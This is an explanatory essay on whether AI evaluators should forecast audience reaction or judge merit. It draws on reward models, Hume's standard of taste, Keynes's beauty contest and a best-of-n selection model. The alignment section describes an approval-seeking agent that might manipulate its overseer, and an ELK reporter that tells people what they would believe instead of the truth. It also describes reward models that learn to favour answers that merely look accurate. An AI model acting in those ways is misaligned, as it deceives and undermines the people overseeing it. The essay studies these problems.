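# Predicting Audience Reaction versus Judging Merit as Targets for AI Evaluators

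## Two questions an AI evaluator can be asked

An AI evaluator is a model that scores, ranks or chooses between pieces of work, such as short stories, research abstracts, corrections attached to social media posts, or another model's answers. Researchers and companies use these models where human assessment would be too slow or too expensive. Two targets are common. Developers may ask or train an evaluator to forecast what an audience will do or say (a reaction target) or to assess how good the work is by stated standards (a merit target).

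Suppose two people have each written a story in answer to the same prompt. A developer could ask an evaluator which story will get more upvotes from the readers of a particular forum, or which is better, judged by imagery, dramatic tension, structure, energy of style and depth of ideas. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench*, a benchmark for the automated assessment of fiction from r/WritingPrompts, a section of Reddit where members post stories and readers vote on them. They drafted six instruction templates for the same pairs of stories. Three instruct the evaluator to compare the stories' quality, and three to predict which story the Reddit community would upvote more.

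The templates for the two questions are more alike than the questions themselves. The longest upvote template describes popular stories as having original ideas, an engaging style, emotional impact and sound technique; one of the merit templates lists originality, emotional impact and technical skill. A model could write nearly the same paragraph of reasoning in response to either. The questions differ in what would make an answer wrong. A forecast that story A will get more upvotes is wrong if story B gets more, however well A is written. A vote count cannot refute a judgment that A has more merit. A critic has to argue that B meets the standards better, and a critic who rejects the standards will not accept the judgment at all. Forecasts are therefore easy to check, which is a large part of why they appeal to people who build evaluators, including people who care about merit.

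### How LLM judges and reward models work

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed in writing to evaluate work. The developer puts the instructions, the work and a required answer format into one prompt, and a program extracts the verdict from the model's reply. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduces an influential example from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. The model must compare two answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, disregard their length and order, explain itself briefly and give its verdict in a fixed form. LLM judges usually work zero-shot, from instructions alone, without training on examples of the task. Because the order of the two texts can sway the verdict, Fein and colleagues ran their pairs in both orders and averaged the results.

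A reward model gets its target from examples. Developers train it to give higher scores to outputs that people preferred, and then use it to select outputs or to train other models. In the standard construction, which Lambert sets out, the developer takes a language model and adds a small final layer that reduces a text to a single number, r. The training data are pairs of texts, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". A formula known as the Bradley–Terry model converts the two scores into a probability that text A wins the comparison with text B:

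P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training makes the choices in the data as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected). The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A high score therefore doesn't show that a story is good by any absolute standard, since the better of two dreadful stories still gets the higher score.

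This arithmetic doesn't refer to quality either. The scores will track correctness if the pairs consist of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems, and raters' choices if human raters chose between the texts. Lambert describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is "of high quality", then explains this as meaning that it was the chosen answer in a pair. A reward model trained on raters' choices therefore predicts a reaction, namely which text those raters would pick under the instructions they were given. Those instructions may well concern merit, and raters whose employer asks them to choose the more accurate answer are giving a different reaction from readers who click what amuses them. But raters who cannot check a fact will choose the answer that looks accurate, and the model then learns to score answers by how accurate they look.

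The two designs can also be combined. Fein and colleagues trained some language models to read a pair of stories and reply with only A or B, and an evaluator of this kind can be both given an instruction and trained on labels.

A platform can rank items by an evaluator's scores, and a company can use them to filter a large collection of text. In best-of-n selection, a developer has a model produce n candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A developer can also use the score as a reward, training the model to produce higher-scoring text. A mistaken target does the most harm in training, because the model can learn to produce texts that the evaluator misjudges.

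### Four places where a target enters

An evaluator's instruction, its training labels, the data developers test it on, and the name they give its score each imply a target, and these targets may differ.

The instruction is the easiest to inspect. *PReMISE* (2026), a study of scoring guides for LLM judges, argues that the guide is part of the measuring instrument, so changing the guide changes what the judge measures even when the model stays the same. A good merit instruction can be very narrow. Weibo Annotations lets users of the Chinese platform Weibo attach corrections to posts, and *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) includes an instruction for scoring only the evidence in these notes. A bare assertion scores 1, and a 5 requires specific support that connects the evidence to the conclusion without guesswork. A link marker alone does not count as evidence, and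 popularity does not affect the score.

Training labels can override the wording of an instruction. Suppose a developer writes "pick the better story" above forty thousand pairs of stories, and the label in each pair marks the story with more votes. Training rewards the model for picking the upvoted story, so the model learns to treat "better" as "got more votes". An evaluator told to judge quality may therefore have learned from votes, and a reader who sees only the instruction could not tell.

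A zero-shot judge isn't trained on labels for the task, but votes can still influence it through the test data. Fein and colleagues tried their six templates on 500 pairs and, for each family of models, adopted the template whose verdicts most often matched the upvotes. If that was a merit template, the judge would be instructed to assess quality, but with an instruction chosen for how well its verdicts matched the upvotes.

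*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (Ling, Kong and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) present evaluators that work from upvote or citation prompts. The first paper calls what its evaluator measures creativity, and the second calls it scientific taste. The second explicitly defines scientific taste in terms of expected citations, so a careful reader can see what the score measures, but someone who sees only the name cannot.

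"Quality" is the loosest name of all. Companies that train language models filter web text by a "quality score", though *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) observes that "high-quality" has no clear definition for such data. One common filter is a small classifier that scores each web page by its resemblance to a set of good examples. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), those examples include answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" with the highest karma, Reddit's tally of votes. The developers of the language model *Olmo 3* (2025) built a similar classifier, with answers from that forum among the positive examples. For a German language model, the developers in *From Data to Device* (2026) had an LLM judge rate the educational quality of sample texts from 0 to 5, then trained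 a smaller model on those ratings to score the rest. Both methods produce a quality score, but the first relies partly on readers' votes and the second on a model's ratings of merit.

*No Note Is an Island* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) keeps the two targets apart by setting separate tasks for the same Weibo notes. The quality task covers relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, each on a five-point scale with written anchors. The engagement task is to predict the sum of a note's likes, comments and reposts. Engagement here means recorded behaviour, which the quality scale does not use.

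### From clicks to considered verdicts

"Reaction" covers very different acts. People click before they read, so a click mostly reflects the appeal of a headline or picture. Time spent reading or watching carries some information about the content, although people also linger over things they dislike. A like or a vote is a deliberate sign of approval or disapproval, and a rating also separates mild liking from enthusiasm. In a survey, people say whether they wanted or valued an item, and this stated preference may contradict their clicks. Recommender systems have moved part of the way along this range, from clicks towards surveys. The range extends beyond surveys to the verdict of people who know the subject, have agreed on standards and have had time to reflect.

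The same item can draw reactions from more than one point on the range. On the website of *Der Standard*, the newspaper that supplied the data for *The News Comment Gap and Algorithmic Agenda Setting in Online Forums* (2024), registered readers vote comments up or down, and journalists pin a few to the top of the discussion as editors' picks. An evaluator that forecasts votes and one that forecasts pins would both have a reaction target, but they would be forecasting different people doing different jobs. The raters in the work of Fan and colleagues are further along the range than the journalists. Six experienced users of the annotation scheme discussed a codebook and scored the notes independently, and their scores were averaged.

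Further along this order, the people reacting tend to know more, take longer and answer a question closer to "is this good?". The order is only rough, since an upvote at the end of a long story may reflect more thought than a tick in a survey box, and an expert may cite a paper in order to attack it. Reactions also get harder to collect, fairly steadily, along the same order. A website records millions of clicks as a by-product of running, while a considered verdict takes an expert an afternoon. The reactions that are easiest to collect for training are therefore mostly the ones furthest from a judgement of merit.

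### Popularity, exposure and substitution

A forecaster of audience reaction must also account for causes outside the work. *HotComment* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for predicting which online comments become popular, represents popularity as π(c | x, p, a), where c is the comment, x the article or video it responds to, p the platform and a the state of the audience that sees it. On this account, popularity depends on all four, so the same comment can do well on one site and poorly on another.

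Merit by stated standards depends on fewer variables than audience reaction does. In the same notation, one might write it as q(c | x, s), where s is the standards. The source content x is still needed because a correction can only be relevant to a particular claim, but the platform and audience don't matter unless the standards mention a readership, as they would for a children's book. For example, moving a well-evidenced note to another site doesn't weaken its evidence. Reaction does depend on platform and audience, so an evaluator that sees only the text lacks some of what it needs to forecast reaction, and in effect has to assume the platform and audience of its training data. Wu and colleagues respond by training a separate predictor for each platform and simulating different groups of users. However, they label the most-liked comments in their data "high-quality (popular)", which equates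 quality with popularity even though their definition had separated the two.

The most troublesome outside cause is exposure, the number of people shown an item, which affects the number of reactions whatever the item's quality. A weak story seen by 10,000 people and upvoted by 1 per cent of them gets 100 votes, while a much better story seen by 500 and upvoted by 10 per cent gets 50. Fan and colleagues illustrate the problem with two notes on the same misleading post. The platform never displayed the first, an evidence-based correction, but it did display the second, an unsupported dismissal, which drew a large response.

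Dataset builders try to correct for this. Fein and colleagues kept a pair of stories only if the one with more votes had appeared later and so had less time to gather them. Tong and colleagues compare papers from the same field and year. Such matching accounts for time, but it cannot fully remove the effect of a prominent place on the page or, for a paper, a famous author, because those raise exposure even among items of the same age.

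Votes, clicks and raters' choices can all serve as a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the value they want. Using a proxy is not a mistake in itself, since the intended value often can't be measured. Substitution occurs when the two diverge and decisions follow the proxy without anyone having chosen this. For example, a magazine's editors might want well-reported articles on the front page but use an evaluator trained on shares. This does no harm as long as the well-reported articles are also the most shared. Substitution begins when they no longer are, and the evaluator's picks fill the front page with widely shared articles while the editors still believe they are selecting for good reporting. It is not substitution when a publisher selects for shares because shares are the goal.

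To establish substitution at the magazine, an investigator would need some record of what the editors wanted and a measure of reporting quality that is not derived from shares. The investigator could then examine the articles on which that measure and the share counts disagree. A merely bad evaluator would err in both directions on these articles, whereas substitution would produce errors that tend to favour widely shared ones. Neither a misleading name for the score nor a low correlation between shares and quality across the whole magazine would be enough, since the low correlation shows only that the front page could go wrong.

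Experiments can give better evidence of what causes an evaluator's scores. Researchers could attach a high or low share count to an unchanged article and see whether its "quality" score changes. They could also increase n in best-of-n selection and check whether independently measured quality keeps rising with the evaluator's score. Both experiments check what test designers call discriminant validity, which means that a score for one criterion should not reflect another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this concept to LLM judges.

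The intended value has to come from the people making the decision, and it is not always the obvious one. *DataComp-LM* (2024) introduced the recipe for web-text filters with Reddit votes in their training data. Its goal was to select text useful for training language models, although using votes can look like substituting popularity for good writing. The paper compared filters by training models on the text each one kept and then testing those models. Whether the votes displaced the intended value therefore depends on how the trained models perform, and the quality of the prose matters only indirectly.

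## Whether merit is more than the reaction of a suitable audience

Anyone who accuses an evaluator of substituting popularity for merit assumes that the two differ. This assumption is easy to defend for the evidence in a correction to a social media post, because whether a source supports a claim doesn't depend on how many people like the correction. It is harder to defend for a story. If a story's merit lies in its effect on readers, then predicting the reactions of the right readers could also predict its merit.

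### Hume's qualified judges

David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), discusses the proverb that there is no disputing about tastes. On this view, a feeling doesn't represent anything outside itself, so a thousand readers can have a thousand different feelings about one poem without any of them being mistaken. Hume replies that nobody sticks to the proverb when two writers seem very unequal. People would ignore a critic who ranked John Ogilby, a minor seventeenth-century poet, as Milton's equal.

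Hume still agrees with the proverb that beauty belongs to feeling and is not a property of the poem. What the poem does have is qualities that naturally tend to produce certain feelings in people. A reader can miss the feeling through some defect, as a man with a fever can't judge flavours. The standard of taste is then the "joint verdict" of judges without such defects, and Hume requires five things of them:

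- Delicacy, meaning the ability to notice small qualities in a mixture. A judge without it responds only to the obvious features of a work.
- Practice in the particular art. An unpractised judge has a confused impression and can say at most that the whole is good or bad.
- Comparison between works of different excellence. Even a crude painting has some lustre of colour, and a person who has seen nothing better will admire it.
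- Freedom from prejudice. The judge must set aside friendship or rivalry with the author, and must take up the position of the audience the author was addressing.
- Good sense. A work has a purpose and parts that serve it, and it takes reasoning to see whether they do.

Hume illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine. Both call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everyone laughs at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Hume adds that their taste would have been just as fine if nobody had emptied the barrel, though it would have been harder to convince the bystanders. Whether a judgement is right is separate from whether anyone can check it, which matters when choosing a target for an evaluator.

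Hume asks how to tell true judges from pretenders, and answers that this is a question of fact, which people can argue about with evidence. This is convincing for practice and prejudice, since we can find out what critics have read and who their friends are. It is less convincing for delicacy. Few works contain anything like the key in Hume's wine barrel, which independently confirmed what the tasters had noticed. The usual sign that critics can notice fine beauties is that they admire works that have them, which is circular. Hume escapes the circle by testing delicacy against models that many nations and ages have admired. Homer pleased readers in Athens and Rome and still pleased them in Paris and London two thousand years later, whereas a reputation that rests on authority or prejudice fades once foreigners and later generations read the work. Hume's standard therefore depends on both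 a small, qualified audience and a vast one whose judgment forms over centuries, and a week of upvotes doesn't represent either.

The standard also has gaps that Hume accepts. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no defect explains the difference. In such cases, Hume says, we look for a standard in vain. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Aesthetics* warns against reading this one late essay apart from the rest of Hume's philosophy.)

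### What people approve and what deserves approval

Philosophers call an account of value response-dependent if it explains value through people's responses under specified conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives an example: a person is admirable if anyone who knew all the facts and reflected on them adequately would admire that person. These conditions are descriptive, so a psychologist could in principle find out whether they hold and what people then admire.

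Fitting-attitude accounts replace the descriptive conditions with a normative relation. On these accounts, a person is admirable if they merit admiration, whether or not anybody admires them. People can have good reasons to approve of something that has no merit. If a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud, you have an excellent reason to value it, but the threat doesn't make the mud valuable. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem, and it threatens any theory that defines value as whatever there is reason to value. In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way avoid the problem by taking fittingness as basic instead of defining it through reasons.

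People on voting sites often vote for reasons unrelated to merit. An author's friends, for example, may upvote a weak story out of loyalty. These are real votes that a good forecaster would predict, but they carry no information about the story's merit. A developer who wants to remove them from the training data has to decide which reasons for voting bear on merit, which is itself a judgement about merit.

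Critics think fitting-attitude accounts get the explanation backwards, since a good story surely merits admiration because it is good. The accounts also offer no procedure for identifying merit, since the only way to collect labels for deserved admiration is to ask people whether they think a work deserves it. A developer can therefore mostly ignore the dispute between fitting-attitude and response-dependent theories. Under either, the developer has to rely on the conclusions of careful, informed people, which a response-dependent theorist may regard as settling the question and a fitting-attitude theorist as good evidence. An upvote count is at most indirect evidence on both views.

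### When judges forecast one another

Hume's judges have to respond to the work itself, but in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes describes a newspaper competition in which the judges respond to each other. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors. Each reader therefore does best by picking the faces that others will pick. But the others reason in the same way, so everyone ends up guessing "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be".

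Keynes was writing about professional investors, for whom it is sensible to act on what they expect the market to pay. It makes no sense to pay 25 for a share you think is worth 30 if you also think the market will price it at 20 in three months. Prize judges can behave the same way. Suppose ten judges each prefer story A, believe the others prefer story B, and want to be on the winning side. All ten vote for B. An outside evaluator that forecast a win for B would be right about the vote, even though every judge preferred A.

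Forecasting sincere reactions is safer than forecasting reactions that are themselves guesses about popularity. When readers vote for what they enjoyed, a model can learn from their votes what people enjoy. The record becomes less informative as more of the reactions become guesses about what will be popular, as when a publisher bids for a manuscript because it expects rival publishers to bid.

Keynes considers the objection that a patient investor, buying on real long-term prospects, should beat the gamblers in the end. He answers that such investors exist and that it matters a great deal whether they predominate, but they do harder work, need more money to sit out the fluctuations, and look rash to the committees that oversee them. In his words, it is "better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". A merit evaluator would be in a similar position if its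 developers scored it by agreement with the market, because it would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with the market.

### The case for forecasting reaction

The practical argument for predicting reactions is that forecasts are easy to check, though publishing a forecast may change the outcome. For open-ended work, developers often have no comparable way to check judgments of merit. Tong and colleagues observe that there is no objective and universal criterion for scoring a single research idea. The best reply, which draws on Hume's story of the wine barrel, is that a successful check shows the evaluator is right about the reaction, but the ease of checking is no evidence that the reaction tracks merit. Some standards of merit can also be checked, such as whether a proof is valid or a quotation matches its source.

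Probably the strongest argument concerns legitimacy. Somebody has to choose a merit evaluator's standards, and a company that ranks millions of stories by its own rubric gains considerable influence over what people read. If the company instead ranks stories by how much it predicts readers will like them, readers' tastes decide. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject preferences as the ultimate standard but share the worry about developers imposing their own values. They expect that an attempt to build one powerful AI system to serve all of humanity would more likely produce a "tyranny of creator values".

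A company that forecasts reactions still chooses the audience, the kind of reaction and when to count it. Deferring to a majority can also be unjust. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if most annotators are insensitive to some forms of discrimination, a model that pools their harm ratings will almost certainly cause harm. They propose that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards for each kind of AI system. This would still defer to the public, but to the standards it agrees on rather than its reaction to each item. Such negotiation takes a lot of work, and few developers of a story-ranking model are likely to organise it.

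People also dispute merit. Hume noticed that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing, because these are words of praise, but that the agreement vanishes when critics discuss particular works. A rubric that rewards originality and emotional impact may win general assent only because those are words of praise too. Still, some comparisons are less disputed than others. Critics who disagree about Ovid and Horace still agree that Milton is better than Ogilby. Predicting audience reaction instead of judging merit doesn't settle the disputes, because people who disagree about merit will tend to disagree about whose reaction should count.

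### The case for judging merit

Audiences make mistakes, and an accurate forecast of their reaction includes those mistakes. Readers may not know enough to see that a statistic is false, or an author may flatter them. They may also be in a hurry. Hume describes a "flutter or hurry of thought" on first reading, and a florid kind of beauty that pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. If readers will believe an invented statistic, the correct forecast is that they will believe it, and the developer doesn't learn whether the statistic is true. A merit evaluator can at least judge that the audience is wrong.

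A defender of forecasting can reply that the developer should pick a better audience. The evaluator could forecast what readers will think after they look up the statistic, or when they reread the story a month later. The defender can add that a merit evaluator has no special access to the truth, so its ability to overrule a mistaken audience also lets it overrule one that is right. That error may go unnoticed because there is no outcome to compare the judgment against.

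Some works are meant mainly to produce a reaction. Hume holds that we should judge a work by how well it serves its purpose, and that the purpose of eloquence is to persuade, of poetry to please, and of history to instruct. A critic who ignored whether jokes made people laugh would be judging the wrong thing. But readers can feel instructed by a false history. A predicted reaction is therefore good evidence of merit when a work's purpose is to produce a feeling, but much weaker evidence when readers can be wrong about whether the work has achieved its purpose.

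### The same choice in alignment theory

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have faced this choice in a more formal setting. Paul Christiano's essay *Approval directed agents*, on the website Arbital, describes an agent called Arthur with an overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur's target is a reaction, but a hypothetical one. Because the real Hugh never has to rate anything, the imagined Hugh can have hours for every decision, along with assistants, powerful computers and hindsight.

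Hugh's judgement still limits Arthur, who makes the chess moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves an optimal player would make. How Hugh rates actions also matters. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and expects Hugh to know whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur crosses. One of Christiano's remedies is for Hugh to penalise a fatal crossing heavily and excess caution only slightly. If needless waiting scored 0.995, waiting would have the higher expected rating. A bare choice between text A and text B has the same weakness as Hugh's first scheme, because it records which text a person chose but not how bad the other would have been.

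An agent that maximises approval might also try to change the person who approves. A 2026 essay, *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, describes a defence that draws on the researcher Abram Demski (IDA is a training scheme that Christiano proposed for building such agents). The agent should follow the overseer's present opinion of a plan, not the opinion the overseer will hold after it has run. A brainwashed overseer would rate the brainwashing highly, but the overseer today would reject it. For persuasive writing, a developer can similarly ask either what readers will believe after reading the text or whether they would approve beforehand of being persuaded that way.

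The essay doesn't claim to have made this work. No human could inspect the billions of plans involved, so the agent needs a learned imitation of the overseer, which may judge plans differently from the overseer. The imitation also couldn't usefully evaluate a plan that the overseer couldn't understand. A commenter on the essay asks what would correct imagined approval if it drifted from what is actually good.

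*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how a model trained to report the truth might instead learn to forecast what humans would believe. In its thought experiment, an AI system guards a diamond by means too complicated for people to follow. A prediction model forecasts what will happen under each plan and what the camera will show. Under some plans, a thief takes the diamond and the camera still shows it in place. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to use the prediction model's internal information to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on simple cases, where people can be confident of the answer.

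Two different kinds of reporter could pass this training. A "direct translator" puts the prediction model's information into human terms, and so gives the answer that a person should believe. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the footage. Their answers are identical on the simple cases, so those cases don't determine which one the developers will get. Mistakes in the training data favor the wrong one, the human simulator. If people label 1,000 scenes and the footage misleads them in ten, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 990.

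*ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center's report on a contest for solutions, describes a strategy that uses pairs of worlds with identical footage. The diamond is safe in one world and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answers in both, so developers could reward reporters whose answers depend on what actually happened.

A reward model that scores answers by how accurate they look to raters behaves like a human simulator. The parallel is closest when there is a fact that raters can get wrong, as with the diamond. How far it extends to stories depends on which account of merit is right. On a response-dependent account, fully informed and reflective readers could not be wrong about a story's merit, so a perfect simulator of those readers would be a perfect judge.

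Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a preference is only an ordering of two options, which people construct from reasons and values. Someone might choose a film, for example, because it seems artistic enough to be worth watching. A model that learns only the ordering will have trouble extending it to new cases in ways the person would endorse. Raters who compare a model's answers are usually told to judge how well each one meets a criterion such as truthfulness, rather than to report their own wishes. Their choices are therefore "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, which provide data about the standard that an evaluator should learn.

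When a rater picks a confident, false answer, that choice is correct by definition if the target is the raters' preferences, but it is a mistake the developer should fix if the target is truthfulness. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) takes up the argument and adds that preference data are a snapshot, while users and the world keep changing. The argument is persuasive for tasks with an agreed criterion, but it gives less guidance to someone ranking stories for a forum, where members may share no standard beyond what they like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave it to society to decide what the standards should be.

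### Forecasting a considered verdict

Much of this argument points towards a middle position, in which the evaluator predicts what informed people would conclude after careful thought. Developers can still check these predictions by assembling such people and asking them, and the evaluator can disagree with popular opinion. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a recent technical version. Developers train a model on judgements made under oversight of varying quality, with that quality stated in the input, and at deployment ask for the judgement of an "ideal" evaluator. They hope the model will extend the pattern from weak to strong oversight. They can test this up to the best overseers they have, but beyond that they rely on extrapolation.

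The position leaves open who counts as informed. A panel of novelists and a panel of devoted forum readers might both meet Hume's requirements and still choose different stories. The developer has to pick the panel, which raises the legitimacy problem again.

An appeal to reflection also leaves open how long people should reflect and how far reflection may change them. In his Arbital essay, Christiano favours a few hours under normal conditions, because a person who thought for a very long time might end up with different priorities or become convinced that they live in a simulation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution for a related reason. More information can correct a belief, but when a person's values change through drift or by choice, the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so the forecaster needs another reason to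 choose between them.

Hume also allowed that some differences in taste between qualified readers are blameless. If half of all qualified readers prefer Ovid and half prefer Horace, it is accurate to forecast a 50 per cent chance that any one of them will prefer Ovid. An evaluator that can't tell the two poets apart would give the same forecast. To be useful, an evaluator would have to report how much it expects readers to disagree separately from its own uncertainty.

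Considered verdicts also take more effort to collect than records of reaction, so researchers may use those records instead. Tong and colleagues invoke Hume's joint verdict and Kant's idea of a shared sense of taste, then use citation counts as the verdict of the scientific community. The researchers who cite papers have practice and opportunities for comparison, but nobody has checked them for prejudice or asked them whether the papers they cite are good.

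## A model of when forecasting reaction selects for merit

An editor has sixteen stories and room for one. The editor could run the story a forecaster expects readers to like most, or the one a merit judge rates highest. If the editor wants the best story, the right choice depends on how closely readers' reactions follow merit and how accurate each evaluator is. A small model shows how these factors trade off. It treats merit as a quantity that can differ from reaction, though anyone who agrees with Hume can take merit to be the joint verdict of qualified judges.

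### The selection formula

Give every story a merit Q and an appeal A. Appeal covers everything except merit that affects the reaction, such as a catchy title, a famous author or a prominent place on the page. Let both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), independently of each other. The reaction is then

R = rQ + √(1 − r²)A

where r is the correlation between reaction and merit. The square root keeps the standard deviation of R at 1. If r is 0.6, for example, R = 0.6Q + 0.8A.

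The forecaster's scores have correlation f with the reaction, and the merit judge's scores have correlation g with merit. We assume for now that the two evaluators' errors are independent of merit, of appeal and of each other.

In best-of-n selection, the editor keeps the story with the highest score. Write m(n) for the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen and 2.51 for a hundred. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 standard deviations above average when there are sixteen stories. The winner's merit is less exceptional, because a top score is partly luck. With normal distributions, the expected merit is the winning score multiplied by the correlation between scores and merit. That correlation is g for the judge. For the forecaster it is r·f, because the forecasts are connected to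 merit only through the reaction. The expected gains in merit over a random pick are:

- selecting by forecast: r·f·m(n)
- selecting by merit judge: g·m(n)

The forecast is the better selector whenever r·f exceeds g. The number of candidates changes the size of both gains but not which is larger.

This is the strongest practical case for forecasting. Records of reaction are plentiful, so a developer may be able to get f much higher than g, and a good forecast of reaction can select for merit better than a poor assessment of merit does, even though reaction is an imperfect measure of it. But f can't exceed 1, so if g is higher than r, the judge selects better than any forecaster, including a perfect one.

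### Two worked cases

When r = 0.6, f = 0.8 and g = 0.4, votes follow merit fairly well, the forecaster is good and the judge is mediocre. Then r·f is 0.48, and choosing from sixteen stories by forecast gains about 0.85 standard deviations of merit, compared with 0.71 for the judge. A story 0.85 standard deviations above average is better than about 80 per cent of stories, and one 0.71 above is better than about 76 per cent, so the forecast has only a small advantage in merit. Its pick also has about 1.13 standard deviations of extra appeal, which the judge's pick lacks.

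The second case uses values close to those that Fan and colleagues measured for fact-checking notes on Weibo: r = 0.07, f = 0.79 for a forecaster trained on the platform's records, and g = 0.21 for a general model working from instructions alone. Selecting by the forecast gains about 0.10 standard deviations of merit, and selecting by the judge gains about 0.37. The judge's gain is nearly four times as large, even though the forecaster is almost as accurate as in the first case and the judge is only about half as good. Improving the forecaster would hardly help, since even a perfect forecast would gain only 0.12.

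Human ratings of merit are noisy, so the measured values of r and g are probably too low. If the noise is unrelated to the reaction and to the judge's errors, it shrinks both by the same factor. It then doesn't change whether r·f or g is larger, but it does make the gains look smaller than they are.

### When the errors are correlated

The product r·f equals the correlation between forecasts and merit only if the forecaster's errors are unrelated to merit. A forecaster might overrate well-written stories that readers ignore, which makes its predictions of the reaction worse but brings its scores closer to merit. Another might overrate stories with lurid titles, so that its scores are further from merit than r·f implies. With r = 0.6 and f = 0.8, the product is 0.48, but the actual correlation could be anything from 0 to 0.96, depending on the errors.

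A developer should therefore measure that correlation directly on stories that people have rated for merit. This requires some of the expensive ratings that forecasting was meant to avoid, but far fewer than training on them would. With 400 rated stories, the standard error would be about 0.04 in the first case.

The judge's errors may also be related to appeal, for instance if it overrates polished prose. Its gain is still g·m(n), because the measured g already reflects those errors, but it will also select for polish. If the two evaluators merely share some errors, neither gain changes, since the editor uses only one evaluator. Shared errors matter to an editor who averages the two scores, because averaging doesn't cancel them. A language model that answers both questions may well base both answers on the same impression of the text, as one of the models Fan and colleagues tested seems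 to do.

### When producers respond

So far the editor has chosen among stories that already exist. Once writers know that the editor uses the forecast to choose which story runs, they have a reason to write differently.

Suppose an hour of work can raise a story's merit by 0.1 units or its appeal by 0.3 units, and R = 0.6Q + 0.8A. An hour spent on merit adds 0.06 to the reaction, and an hour spent on appeal adds 0.24. Writers who care only about the reaction will therefore spend every hour on appeal. Ten hours of this raise the reaction by 2.4 and leave merit unchanged. Among the old stories, an extra 2.4 of reaction went with an extra 1.44 of merit on average, so an editor who relied on that relationship would wrongly conclude that merit had risen by 1.44.

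A somewhat higher correlation wouldn't prevent this. With the amounts of effort assumed here, working on merit becomes the better choice only if r is above about 0.95. Diminishing returns would help more, since writers who had used up the easy ways to add appeal might turn to merit.

If every writer spends the same ten hours on appeal, all the reactions rise equally and the ranking of stories doesn't change. But if the hours vary between writers with a standard deviation of ten, unrelated to merit, the correlation between reaction and merit falls from 0.6 to 0.23. Even if the developer retrains the forecaster and keeps f at 0.8, r·f drops from 0.48 to about 0.18. The merit judge, with g still at 0.4, is then the better selector.

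Economists call this a multitask problem. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several kinds of effort from a worker but can measure some better than others. The wage is a fixed sum plus a payment for each measured result, and the worker chooses the efforts that maximise expected pay minus the personal cost of working. If that cost depends only on total effort, higher pay for one task draws effort away from the rest. The paper's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

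Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even when some tasks can be measured well. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for others that compete for the same time. They suggest this could explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but give a staff reporter a salary. They also find that employers should separate tasks by how easy they are to measure. If reporters don't write the headlines, for example, a magazine could reward its headline writers for clicks and pay its reporters a salary.

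The conclusion that every hour goes to appeal assumes that readers put up with the result. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can invest in quality or use "gaming tricks", such as clickbait, that take less effort. Both raise engagement, but tricks annoy users, who leave if an item isn't worth their time. Creators who use more tricks must therefore also supply more quality. In one version of the model, with plausible numbers, a creator who uses three units of tricks has to add two units of quality to keep the user. Quality and tricks then rise together across items, which would keep r higher than in the example above.

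Making tricks harder to use can therefore lower the average quality of what users consume, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to compensate. Users in the model can also be worse off under engagement ranking than if the platform recommended acceptable items at random. Immorlica and colleagues looked for the predicted link between tricks and quality in survey responses from 1,730 people about tweets. Angrier tweets had slightly more favourites, with a correlation of 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement. But the researchers measured quality by favourites, so the data can't show whether the angrier tweets were better or only more popular.

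### Goodhart's law

The problem is an instance of Goodhart's law, which usually says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen, and the editor could run into all of them.

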